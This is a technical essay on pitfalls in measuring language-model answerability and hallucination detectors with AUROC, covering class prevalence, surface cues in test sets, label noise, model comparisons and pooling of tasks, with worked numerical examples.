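Precision measured on a balanced test set doesn't carry over to deployment, even when the sampling is random. In the earlier 1,000-query example, the detector had a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 6.3% and a precision of 40%. With the same rates on a balanced test set, its precision would be about 93%, and a reader could easily conclude that the system rarely abstains without good reason. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting TPR and FPR and using the prevalence expected in deployment to calculate precision. If only 1% of users' queries were unanswerable, and the queries in each class scored as they did in the test, the detector's precision would be about 11%.

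## Choosing the test queries

AUROC measures how well a score separates two sets of queries, so it depends on which queries the evaluator chooses for each set. For instance, adding 63 obviously answerable queries to the ten-query example raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.98.

The choice between real test sets can change the AUROC even more. Wagner scored questions by how confident Gemma 2 2B was in its answers. These scores had an AUROC of 0.56 on SelfAware and 0.50 on CREPE, a set of forum questions in which the unanswerable ones rest on a false premise. On template questions about invented countries (unanswerable) and real ones (answerable), the AUROC was 0.90. Wagner's explanation is that the model is less confident when it recognises a name as fictional but answers the other unanswerable questions fluently. Someone who tested only one of these sets could have concluded that answer confidence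 was useless or excellent, depending on the set.

### Surface cues

Unanswerable queries in a test set often differ from answerable ones in wording, length or topic. A detector can get a high AUROC by relying on these differences and then fail on users' queries, where the differences may not exist.

SelfAware, which has two sources of questions, is a clear example. For each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, Wagner sampled 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for Qwen2.5 3B) and trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out questions. Wagner then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question, ignoring their order, and has no access to any language model. Its AUROC was 0.87.

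This doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording, but it makes their high AUROC weak evidence that they detect anything else.

CREPE is a harder test because both classes are real questions from the same Reddit forum, Explain Like I'm Five. Annotators marked which ones contain a false presupposition. Wagner sampled 500 of each kind, at most 300 characters long. The bag-of-words classifier's AUROC fell to 0.59 and the probes' to between 0.69 and 0.73. Using a probe instead of the bag-of-words classifier cuts the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 13% to between 1% and 3% on SelfAware, but only from 41% to between 27% and 31% on CREPE.

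Wagner concludes that most of the separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark. That is plausible, but CREPE's unanswerable questions rest on false premises, which may be harder to detect than the philosophical puzzles and open scientific disputes in SelfAware. The comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

Transfer tests help, because a detector that has learned only the vocabulary of one dataset should do badly on another. Wagner's SelfAware probes had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, close to those of probes trained on CREPE itself. On the questions about invented countries, the SelfAware probe for Gemma 2 2B reached 0.76, and a probe trained on those questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. The probes therefore seem to learn a signal of answerability that isn't tied to one dataset's wording, though the signal is much weaker than 0.97 suggests. The argument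 would be stronger if Wagner also reported how well the bag-of-words classifier transfers.

AUROC suits transfer tests better than TPR at a fixed threshold. Lavi and colleagues derived their activation direction for Llama 3 8B from MuSiQue, where a question counts as unanswerable if a paragraph needed for the answer has been replaced. The direction caught 78% of unanswerable questions on MuSiQue but only 19% on SQuAD 2.0, another set of questions about passages. When Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using SQuAD questions, the figure rose to 78%, so the direction still ranked the questions well and only the threshold was wrong. A conventional classifier trained on the same activations fell from 86% to 11%, but they didn't reset its threshold, so it's unclear how well it still ranked the questions.

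### Checking a test set for cues

Some cues come from how researchers make the unanswerable queries. To build part of AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues copied answerable maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. Each unanswerable version is shorter than its original, so a classifier that only counted words might do well.

Length can be a very strong cue. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 benchmarks using six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It classified statements, mostly answers, rather than queries, but the method also applies to queries. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, the six features alone gave an AUROC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The AUROC was 0.715 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark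 of common misconceptions, and 0.509 on PIQA, which tests physical common sense.

An evaluator of an answerability detector should train a simple baseline classifier on the words and length of the queries, using the same training and test split as the detector, and report both AUROCs. If the dataset contains an answerable and an unanswerable version of the same question, both versions should be in the training set or both in the test set.

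Two scores with the same AUROC can contain different information, so it's also worth measuring what the detector adds to the baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of whether hidden states predict correct answers, a baseline of token probabilities and simple question features had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, so they contained information that the baseline lacked. The first attempt to combine them failed because 24,576 hidden dimensions swamped a handful of question features. Compressing the hidden states first solved this.

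Hidden-state probes often perform only slightly better than text baselines. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.778 for a text baseline and 0.814 for a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that using hidden states instead of prompt features to predict correctness raises accuracy by about three percentage points at most.

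If the baseline does too well, the evaluator can change the test set. Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the surface cues, which left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUROC of the six features to 0.528. Pruning can also remove real differences. As they point out, the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, so negation is partly a legitimate cue. Similarly, users' unanswerable questions may contain more phrases such as "in 2050". It is reasonable for a detector to use cues that will persist in deployment, but the evaluator can't determine from the surface baseline which cues will persist.

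Another option is to balance the cue across the classes. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) used questions about images from UNK-VQA, a dataset whose creators altered the question or the image in five ways and then annotated whether the result was answerable. Kim and colleagues took equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples for each type of alteration, so that spotting the alteration wouldn't reveal the label. The scores they derived from the InstructBLIP model and related tools did little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54. The balancing may not be the reason, since they give no results for an unbalanced sample. The AUROC for answer confidence still differed between types of alteration and was 0.478 on masked images and 0.601 on replaced ones.

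### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

After removing surface cues, an evaluator still has to decide which queries belong in each class. Queries can be correctly answered, wrongly answered or unanswerable, but AUROC compares only two classes, so the evaluator has to merge two of these groups or leave one out.

Wagner measured two of the possible comparisons on SelfAware. The confidence columns below come from small classifiers trained on the probabilities of the model's answer, and the probe columns come from classifiers trained on the model's activations. Wagner counted an answer as correct if it matched one of the benchmark's accepted answers.

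| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Confidence: correct vs wrong | Confidence: answerable vs unanswerable | Probe: correct vs wrong | Probe: answerable vs unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
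| Qwen2.5 14B | 37% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The correct-versus-wrong figures are imprecise because the models gave few correct answers. For Gemma's probe, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.76.

Confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, at 0.64 to 0.84, but separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones at only 0.54 to 0.67. The second comparison merges correct and wrong answers into one "answerable" class. If *c* is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, then

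AUROC = *c* × AUROC(unanswerable vs correct) + (1 − *c*) × AUROC(unanswerable vs wrong).

Suppose confidence can't distinguish unanswerable questions from wrongly answered ones at all. The last term is then (1 − *c*) × 0.5, and confidence separates correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones as well as it separates them from wrongly answered ones. For Gemma, this gives 0.28 × 0.82 + 0.72 × 0.5, or 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.59 for the two smaller Qwen models, 0.64 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen2.5 14B. All five values are within 0.05 of what Wagner measured, even though the calculation doesn't account for Wagner's use of a separately trained classifier for each comparison.

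The low AUROCs for answerability depend heavily on how often these models are wrong. If Gemma answered 90% of the answerable questions correctly and the scores within each state stayed the same, the AUROC would be 0.79. Confidence would separate unanswerable questions from wrongly answered ones no better than it does now, but the test would contain far fewer wrong answers.

Merging the wrong and unanswerable states instead, because the system should abstain on both, hides a different weakness. For example, with figures similar to Gemma's, confidence might separate correct answers from each of the other two states with an AUROC of 0.82, while the probe separates them from unanswerable questions at 0.98 but from wrong answers at only 0.60. With 108 wrongly answered and 150 unanswerable questions, the merged AUROC is 0.82 for both scores, even though the probe would miss many more of the wrong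 answers. The probe's AUROC would be 0.64 if nine tenths of the merged class were wrong answers and 0.94 if nine tenths were unanswerable questions, while confidence would stay at 0.82 in both cases.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting separate AUROCs for wrong versus correct and unanswerable versus correct. (Wagner's abstention policy also keeps the two problems apart, with one threshold for each score.)

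Training labels don't explain why the probe scores wrongly answered questions like correctly answered ones, even though both are labeled answerable. Wagner trained a direction without any wrongly answered questions. It still separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but from correctly answered questions with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

### Dropping unclear cases

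With model-relative labels, evaluators must also decide how to treat questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. In *GRADE*, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, or five for tasks with step-by-step reasoning. They labelled a question answerable if at least 80% of the samples were correct and unanswerable if at most 20% were, except on GSM8K, where the cut-offs were 60% and 40%. They dropped the questions in between, which made up 7.6% of HotpotQA, 12.2% of GSM8K and 23.1% of MMLU.

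The GSM8K figure is odd because accuracy over five samples can't fall strictly between 40% and 60%. A rule that kept questions at both cut-offs would have dropped none, so Wang and colleagues presumably excluded questions at one or both.

Dropping questions that the model gets right about half the time tends to raise AUROC. These questions probably look only partly familiar to the detector too, so their scores are likely to fall near the middle, where the two classes overlap. Removing a question also removes every pair of answerable and unanswerable queries it belongs to from the AUROC calculation.

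Suppose a test set has 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, with 100 of each near the boundary between the two. When the detector ranks pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it orders 85% correctly if both are clear cases, 70% if one is near the boundary and 55% if both are. These three groups make up 64%, 32% and 4% of the pairs.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Correctly ordered |
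|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 64% | 85% |
| One near the boundary | 32% | 70% |
| Both near the boundary | 4% | 55% |

AUROC on the full set is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.79. Without the boundary cases, it is 0.85. Those cases are 20% of the questions, but dropping them removes 36% of the pairs, including most of the hard ones.

Wang and colleagues say that they preserved the integrity of the datasets by keeping the vast majority of samples, but the share of questions kept is a poor guide to how much the filtering changes AUROC. They don't report AUROC with the removed middle questions included, so the size of the change in their results is unknown. The ranking of their detectors is more trustworthy than the absolute values because they tested every detector on the same filtered questions.

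Filtering out boundary questions is reasonable because a question that the model gets right half the time has a nearly random label, which no detector can predict reliably. However, these labels lower a good detector's AUROC only slightly. If the 200 boundary questions in the example had random labels and a detector ordered all other pairs perfectly, its AUROC would still be 0.98. Most of the drop from 0.85 to 0.79 therefore reflects the detector's difficulty with borderline questions, which users will also ask. An evaluator who filters should report AUROC with and without filtering, using a single cut-off or the correctness of one greedy answer to label the full set.

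Selecting only hard cases can mislead too. Wang and colleagues built a set of 500 questions to which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. A baseline that measures agreement between samples could not detect any of them, because the set included only questions with perfect agreement. Their own detector caught 72.6%. The set contains no answerable questions, so these figures are true positive rates, and a system that always abstained would score 100%.

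### Comparing language models

When the labels depend on the model's own answers, two language models are scored on different classes, even if they get the same queries.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC can be used to compare models with different error rates. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls by 18 language models. They call AUROC reliable for such comparisons because it is invariant to class imbalance. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that different models' AUROCs aren't comparable because each model creates its own classification problem.

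AUROC is invariant to class imbalance, so a change in the number of errors alone doesn't affect it. But two models also make different errors, and some errors are easier to detect. Yeats and colleagues found that probes had an AUROC roughly 0.06 higher on average on models with 70 billion parameters than on models with about 8 billion. Among the smaller models, they found almost no correlation between accuracy and AUROC. The error rate is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the larger models may still have made errors that were easier to detect.

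Comparing two models by AUROC can go wrong. Suppose both are tested on the same 1,000 questions, and each has a detector that outputs only "answer" or "abstain", so its AUROC is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a detector | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong without a detector | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong answers the detector prevents | 50 (TPR 50%) | 320 (TPR 80%) |
| Correct answers the detector prevents | 90 (FPR 10%) | 60 (FPR 10%) |
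| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answers users receive | 50 | 80 |
| Correct answers users receive | 810 | 540 |

Model B has the higher AUROC, but its users receive more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. B's detector needn't be better than A's on the questions both models get wrong. Suppose B gets the same 100 questions wrong as A, plus 300 easier ones. If its detector catches 50 of the 100 and 270 of the 300, the total is 320, as in the table. B's whole advantage in AUROC then comes from catching wrong answers to questions that A gets right.

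Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal on a small scale. On 108 diagnostic trials, GPT-4.1 mini was right 96.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 94.4%, but the AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.786 for mini and 0.873 for nano. Mini made only four errors and nano six, so the difference in AUROC could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so one of the two classes was empty and its AUROC was undefined.

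Weaker models don't always have higher AUROCs. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC across 523 image classifiers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the correlation was 0.84 across language models and tasks, although three Llama variants had low accuracy and a high AUROC on the reading test CosmosQA. Because the relationship is inconsistent, an evaluator can't correct the comparison just by adjusting for accuracy.

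Some researchers use M-ratio, a measure from psychology that takes the model's ability into account. As *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes it, M-ratio compares how well confidence tracks correctness with how well an ideal observer's confidence would track it, given the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means that confidence is as informative as that performance allows. Nazzal's exploratory estimate for GPT-4.1 nano was 0.31, despite an AUROC of 0.876. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses M-ratio to check an AUROC comparison that a large gap in ability could have distorted. GPT-5 scored higher on both measures. But M-ratio doesn't measure how many wrong answers users will receive, so anyone choosing between two models still needs the counts in the last two rows of the table.

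Comparing AUROCs is much safer when every detector is tested on the same queries with the same labels. Several detectors on one language model meet this condition if the model's answers stay fixed. Detectors on different language models also meet it if the labels are intrinsic, meaning that whether a query is answerable doesn't depend on the model.

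## Label errors and why imbalance makes them worse

AUROC doesn't depend on class proportions if every query has the right label, but annotators make mistakes, and so do the automatic methods that decide whether a model's answer is right. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin et al., 2025) reports that these methods are sometimes only 85% accurate on popular datasets.

Even an accurate labeller can put many wrong examples in a small class. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries are unanswerable and the labeller is right 95% of the time on each class. On average, it correctly labels 47.5 of the 50 unanswerable queries, but it also labels 5% of the 950 answerable ones, another 47.5, as unanswerable. Half the queries it labels unanswerable are therefore answerable.

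### Errors unrelated to the score

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives how label errors affect AUROC when the errors are independent of the score within each true class. Let *a* be the share of queries labelled unanswerable that really are unanswerable, and *b* the share labelled answerable that really are answerable. The paper calls these TPR and TNR, but they are predictive values, so they depend on how common each class is.

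Now pick one query at random from each labelled class, and write *A* for the true AUROC.

| Labels | Chance of this case | Chance that the query labelled unanswerable scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | *ab* | *A* |
| Both wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 1 − *A* |
| One wrong | *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b* | ½ |

In the last case both queries belong to the same true class, so each is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying across the rows and adding up gives

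observed AUROC = 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5)(*a* + *b* − 1).

Label errors therefore shrink the distance between AUROC and 0.5, multiplying it by *a* + *b* − 1. The next table applies this formula to a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 and the labeller that is right 95% of the time on each class.

| Share of queries unanswerable | *a* | *b* | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.86 |
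| 20% | 0.826 | 0.987 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.679 | 0.994 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.500 | 0.997 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.161 | 0.999 | 0.56 |

The detector and the labeller are equally good in every row, so the differences in observed AUROC come from prevalence. Noisy labels make AUROC depend on class proportions because each labelled class is a mixture of the two true classes, and the mixture changes with prevalence. Observed AUROC falls by the same amount when answerable queries are the rare class. If the labeller were right only 85% of the time, the observed AUROC would be 0.78 at 50% prevalence and 0.59 at 5%.

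At 5% prevalence, nearly all of the drop in AUROC comes from answerable queries mislabelled as unanswerable. Those errors alone would lower the AUROC to 0.71, while the opposite error alone, labelling 5% of the unanswerable queries as answerable, would leave it at 0.90.

Ten years earlier, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* and showed how its two error terms depend on prevalence when labels flip at a fixed rate in each class. They call AUROC "immune to corruption", meaning that the scorer with the highest AUROC on the corrupted labels also has the highest on the clean ones, although the AUROC value itself can change.

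Label errors don't change the detectors' ranking as long as *a* + *b* is more than 1. In their main text, Santilli and colleagues describe AUROC as unbiased under independent errors, but they show in their appendix that it is biased towards 0.5 and that only the ranking is preserved. The errors also make the ranking harder to see. With the labeller above and 5% prevalence, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 would have measured AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.67, so the gap between them halves.

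Menon and colleagues' result also applies when an evaluator has verified unanswerable queries but uses unchecked user traffic as the answerable class. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 1 − π, where π is the share of unanswerable queries in the traffic. The evaluator would measure a true AUROC of 0.90 as 0.88 if π were 5% and as 0.78 if π were 30%. In this case, the error is smaller when unanswerable queries are rarer, because fewer of them end up in the answerable class.

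Some later formulas for the AUROC measured with noisy labels leave out prevalence. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*, where *A* is the true AUROC and *p* is the probability that a label is flipped. This is correct for balanced classes. But with *p* = 5% and a true AUROC of 0.90, the formula gives 0.86 at any prevalence, while the correct value at 5% prevalence is 0.70.

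Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, derive the same result and state that it assumes balanced classes. They simulated detectors with true AUROCs from 0.5 to 1 and put random errors into 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels, and the simulation matched their formula. With balanced classes and 10% errors, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90, while a random one stays at 0.50. Label errors therefore lower the scores of the best detectors most, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to tell them apart. At 5% prevalence, the same error rate would lower the perfect detector's measured AUROC to 0.66.

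They also show that, with balanced classes, one wrong label among *N* can move AUROC by at most about 2/*N*, or 0.002 for 1,000 queries. Imbalance raises that limit. Suppose the set has only 50 unanswerable queries, the AUROC is 0.90, and the labeller marks the lowest-scoring answerable query as unanswerable. That mistake lowers the AUROC to 0.88.

### Errors related to the score

Label errors in real data are rarely independent of the classifier's score. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that annotators and model judges make systematic mistakes that depend on the example, because long source texts and subtle errors are harder to judge.

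Label errors are less harmful if they fall mostly on borderline queries. In the earlier example, assigning random labels to the 200 boundary questions made about 10% of all labels wrong but left the AUROC at 0.98. The formula for independent errors would have given 0.90.

Label errors do more harm when whatever causes them also affects the classifier's score, and answer length is the best-documented cause. Many evaluations label an answer correct if it overlaps enough with a short reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Its F1 version is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers.

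*The Illusion of Progress*, a 2025 re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, gives an example with the reference answer "1813", the year *Pride and Prejudice* came out. A model answered correctly in a twelve-word sentence that included the year. Only one word overlaps with the reference, so the F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.3. With a one-word reference, any correct answer longer than five words fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with an F1 of 0.5 when the reference is "24 episodes".

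Some uncertainty scores also depend on length. A detector that uses the probability of the whole answer multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer answer usually gets a higher uncertainty score. When a model gives a long correct answer, the overlap measure labels it incorrect and the detector gives it a high uncertainty score, so the evaluation counts a needless abstention as a success.

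Santilli and colleagues tested how much label errors matter, using eight uncertainty methods, four question-answering datasets, four models of about 7 billion parameters and seven ways of judging whether an answer is correct. The ranking of the methods changed with the way correctness was judged. Scores based only on answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text embeddings, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness.

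They also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. The two model-based labellers, a prompted judge and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to check factual consistency), agreed best with the human ratings, so shared length bias is a much better explanation of the reordering than a sudden weakness in the judges.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found some of the largest differences when Mistral 7B answered 3,610 real search questions from the NQ-Open dataset. The table compares AUROCs under ROUGE labels with AUROCs under labels from GPT-4o mini, used as a judge. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer is under the model, per token. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, and effective rank measures how spread out the model's activations are.

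| Score | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels | Judge's distance from 0.5 ÷ ROUGE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.31 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.68 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower AUROC. Dividing by the higher AUROC gives a drop of 31%.

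Under ROUGE labels, counting words beat every real detector in the study. Semantic entropy ranked last of the four scores in the table under ROUGE labels but first under the judge's labels.

The last column tests whether errors unrelated to the scores could explain the disagreement. If they could, the ratio would be the same in every row, because each labeller's errors would shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by their own fixed factor. The ratio ranges from 0.24 to 0.68, so at least one labeller's errors are related to the scores. This conclusion doesn't require either set of labels to be correct.

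ROUGE is probably less accurate than the judge. It marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. The human check in *The Illusion of Progress* also favoured the judge, but it used 200 answers chosen because the two labellers often disagreed on them, so an evaluator can't use the error rates from that sample as estimates of *a* and *b* for the whole dataset.

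The size of the problem depends on how long the model's answers are. For Llama 3.1 8B, effective rank averaged 0.765 under ROUGE labels and 0.638 under the judge's labels across three datasets. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, the averages were 0.707 and 0.678. Shorter answers look more like the references, so the two sets of labels differ less.

Researchers can also make an uncertainty method look better by choosing a labeller that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable labeller for each method and counted how often the method then ranked in the top three. Perplexity did so in 44.4% of cases, up from 12.5%, and answer length in 56.2%, up from 31.2%. On one dataset, Liu and colleagues moved a confidence measure from the top of the ranking to the bottom just by changing the similarity cut-off.

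### Sources of cleaner labels

A model judge is usually better than word overlap, but it too can share errors with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model as both detector and judge could inflate the detector's AUROC. A question that misleads the model in one role may also mislead it in the other.

Judges also disagree with each other, and the same judge sometimes gives a different label when asked twice. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately under several judges and prompts and averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04 with one judge, and averaging over four roughly halved it. Averaging makes it harder to pick a judge that gives a favourable result, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage towards 0.5. If every judge's errors reduce a true AUROC of 0.90 to 0.70, the average is also 0.70. A majority vote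 on each label would help more, provided the judges don't all make the same mistakes. Keeping only the answers on which every judge agrees is riskier because it can bias the selection, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compute the only correct output. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark, SALT, from six kinds of generated problem like this, including matrix multiplication and DNA translation. This removes labelling error almost by definition, but the labels are strict. SALT compares outputs position by position, so a model that skips one entry can have all the later ones marked wrong. A detector that does well on SALT may also do less well on other tasks. The ranking of confidence measures on SALT was much closer to their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, than to their ranking on the broader MMLU-Pro exam.

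Liu and colleagues take exact labels from multiple-choice tests instead. They present each option to the model as if the model had written it, compute the model's confidence in it, and use the answer key to label it right or wrong. This takes little effort, but it tests confidence in answers that the model might never give. It also can't evaluate a detector that reads only the query, because such a detector would give every option for a question the same score.

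### Auditing the labels

Most evaluators can't rely on an exact answer key, so they should check labels by hand, separately within each labelled class, starting with the smaller one. In the 1,000-query example, the labeller marks 95 queries as unanswerable. An evaluator who rechecks all 95 and moves the mistakes to the answerable class raises the observed AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90. Rechecking a random 95 of the 905 queries labelled answerable would usually find no errors.

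If the smaller class is too large to recheck in full, a random sample from each class provides estimates of *a* and *b*, and the formula can be run backwards:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The correction is sensitive to *a*. Suppose the evaluator checks 50 of the 95 queries labelled unanswerable and finds 25 labelled correctly. The share of correct labels among all 95 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so the corrected AUROC could be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.00. Checking the other 45 would be worth the effort.

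The correction also assumes that label errors are independent of the detector's scores within each true class, which the audit can test. Among the queries found to be answerable, the evaluator compares the scores of correctly and incorrectly labelled queries, then does the same for the unanswerable ones. If the mislabelled answerable queries have unusually high scores, the errors favour the detector and the formula will overcorrect.

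The audit sample must not depend on the detector's scores. Rechecking only the "answerable" queries that the detector ranked highest, because they look like its worst mistakes, corrects label errors that lower its measured AUROC and leaves the ones that raise it.

Human annotators also make mistakes, so each query needs more than one annotator, and the annotators shouldn't see the scores. Their instructions can also cause errors. Santilli and colleagues told annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a wrong reference would have produced a wrong label however careful the annotators were.

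Finally, when the labels depend on the model's answers, the evaluator should compute the AUROC of answer length alone under both the original and audited labels. Length can be a real signal, and for Mistral it still had an AUROC of 0.634 under the judge's labels. A much higher AUROC under the original labels, like Mistral's 0.934, means that the labeller is penalising long answers. Detectors that read only the query need this check too, because they can learn to recognise questions that tend to get long answers.

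## Pooling several tasks or kinds of query

Evaluators often combine several datasets and report one AUROC. This pooled AUROC compares unanswerable queries with answerable ones both within each task and across tasks. The cross-task comparisons can make a detector look much better or much worse than it is on any single task.

### Within-task and cross-task pairs

Suppose task *i* supplies a share *q*ᵢ of all queries, and a share πᵢ of its queries are unanswerable. The overall prevalence π is the sum of *q*ᵢπᵢ over the tasks. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the chance that a random unanswerable query from task *i* outscores a random answerable query from task *j*, with ties counting half. Then

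pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ [*q*ᵢπᵢ / π] × [*q*ⱼ(1 − πⱼ) / (1 − π)] × *A*ᵢⱼ.

The first bracket is the share of unanswerable queries that come from task *i*, and the second is the share of answerable queries that come from task *j*. When *i* = *j*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the AUROC within that task. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) used this decomposition to compare how risk scores rank different groups of people.

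*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives an example with six cases. In the first task, two unanswerable queries score 0.9 and 0.8 and an answerable one scores 0.4. In the second, an unanswerable query scores 0.6 and two answerable ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so pooled AUROC is 0.89, but AUROC is 1 within the first task and 0.5 within the second. Five of the nine pairs compare queries from different tasks, and all five are in the right order.

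Pooled AUROC depends on each task's share of the queries even if every *A*ᵢⱼ stays the same, because changing the mix changes the score distribution within each class. If the second task supplied 90% of the queries in this example, pooled AUROC would be 0.61.

### A score that only identifies the task

Suppose two tasks have 100 queries each, of which 90 are unanswerable in the first and 10 in the second. A detector gives every query in the first task a score of 1 and every query in the second a score of 0.

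| Unanswerable query from | Answerable query from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 90 × 10 = 900 | tied |
| First task | Second task | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | right order |
| Second task | First task | 10 × 10 = 100 | wrong order |
| Second task | Second task | 10 × 90 = 900 | tied |

The detector can't distinguish between queries in the same task, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5. Its pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000, or 0.90. The difference comes entirely from the gap in prevalence. If 60% of queries in one task and 40% in the other were unanswerable, pooled AUROC would be 0.60, and with equal prevalences it would be 0.50.

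The task shares matter too. If the first task supplied only a tenth of the queries, pooled AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.74.

Surface cues can produce a similar result within one dataset, but when tasks are pooled, the detector only needs to tell the tasks apart. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests scores for detecting deception, with different prompts in place of different tasks. One score's AUROC on responses from a Qwen model rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when the test set also included prompts that asked for false statements.

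Pooling can also change which method scores best. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence scores on a benchmark with four parts, covering audio, images and combinations of the two. One baseline asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. With answers from the model MiniCPM-o 4.5, this baseline had a higher pooled AUROC than the researchers' own combined score, 0.698 against 0.650. When AUROC was calculated within each part and then averaged, the baseline was slightly lower, at 0.656 against 0.660.

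Ghinassi and colleagues call pooled AUROC a biased summary because the model states higher confidence on the parts where it succeeds more often. "Biased" is too strong if the system will use one threshold for all four parts. It should then abstain more often on the parts where the model fails more often, and lower confidence on those parts helps it do so. But pooled AUROC shows little about whether the score can pick out wrong answers within the audio questions.

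### A score that is perfect within each task

The opposite failure occurs when a detector ranks queries well within each task but uses a different range of scores for each one. Suppose two tasks are the same size, and half the queries in each are unanswerable. In the first task, answerable queries score 0.1 and unanswerable ones score 0.2. In the second, answerable queries score 0.8 and unanswerable ones score 0.9.

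AUROC is 1 within each task. The only pairs in the wrong order are those that compare an unanswerable query from the first task with an answerable query from the second. These make up a quarter of all pairs, so pooled AUROC is 0.75.

A system with one threshold for both tasks has a real problem here. At 0.5 it answers the whole first task and abstains on the whole second task, so TPR and FPR are both 50%. At 0.15 it abstains on every unanswerable query but also on half the answerable ones. A system with separate thresholds, 0.15 for the first task and 0.85 for the second, makes no mistakes.

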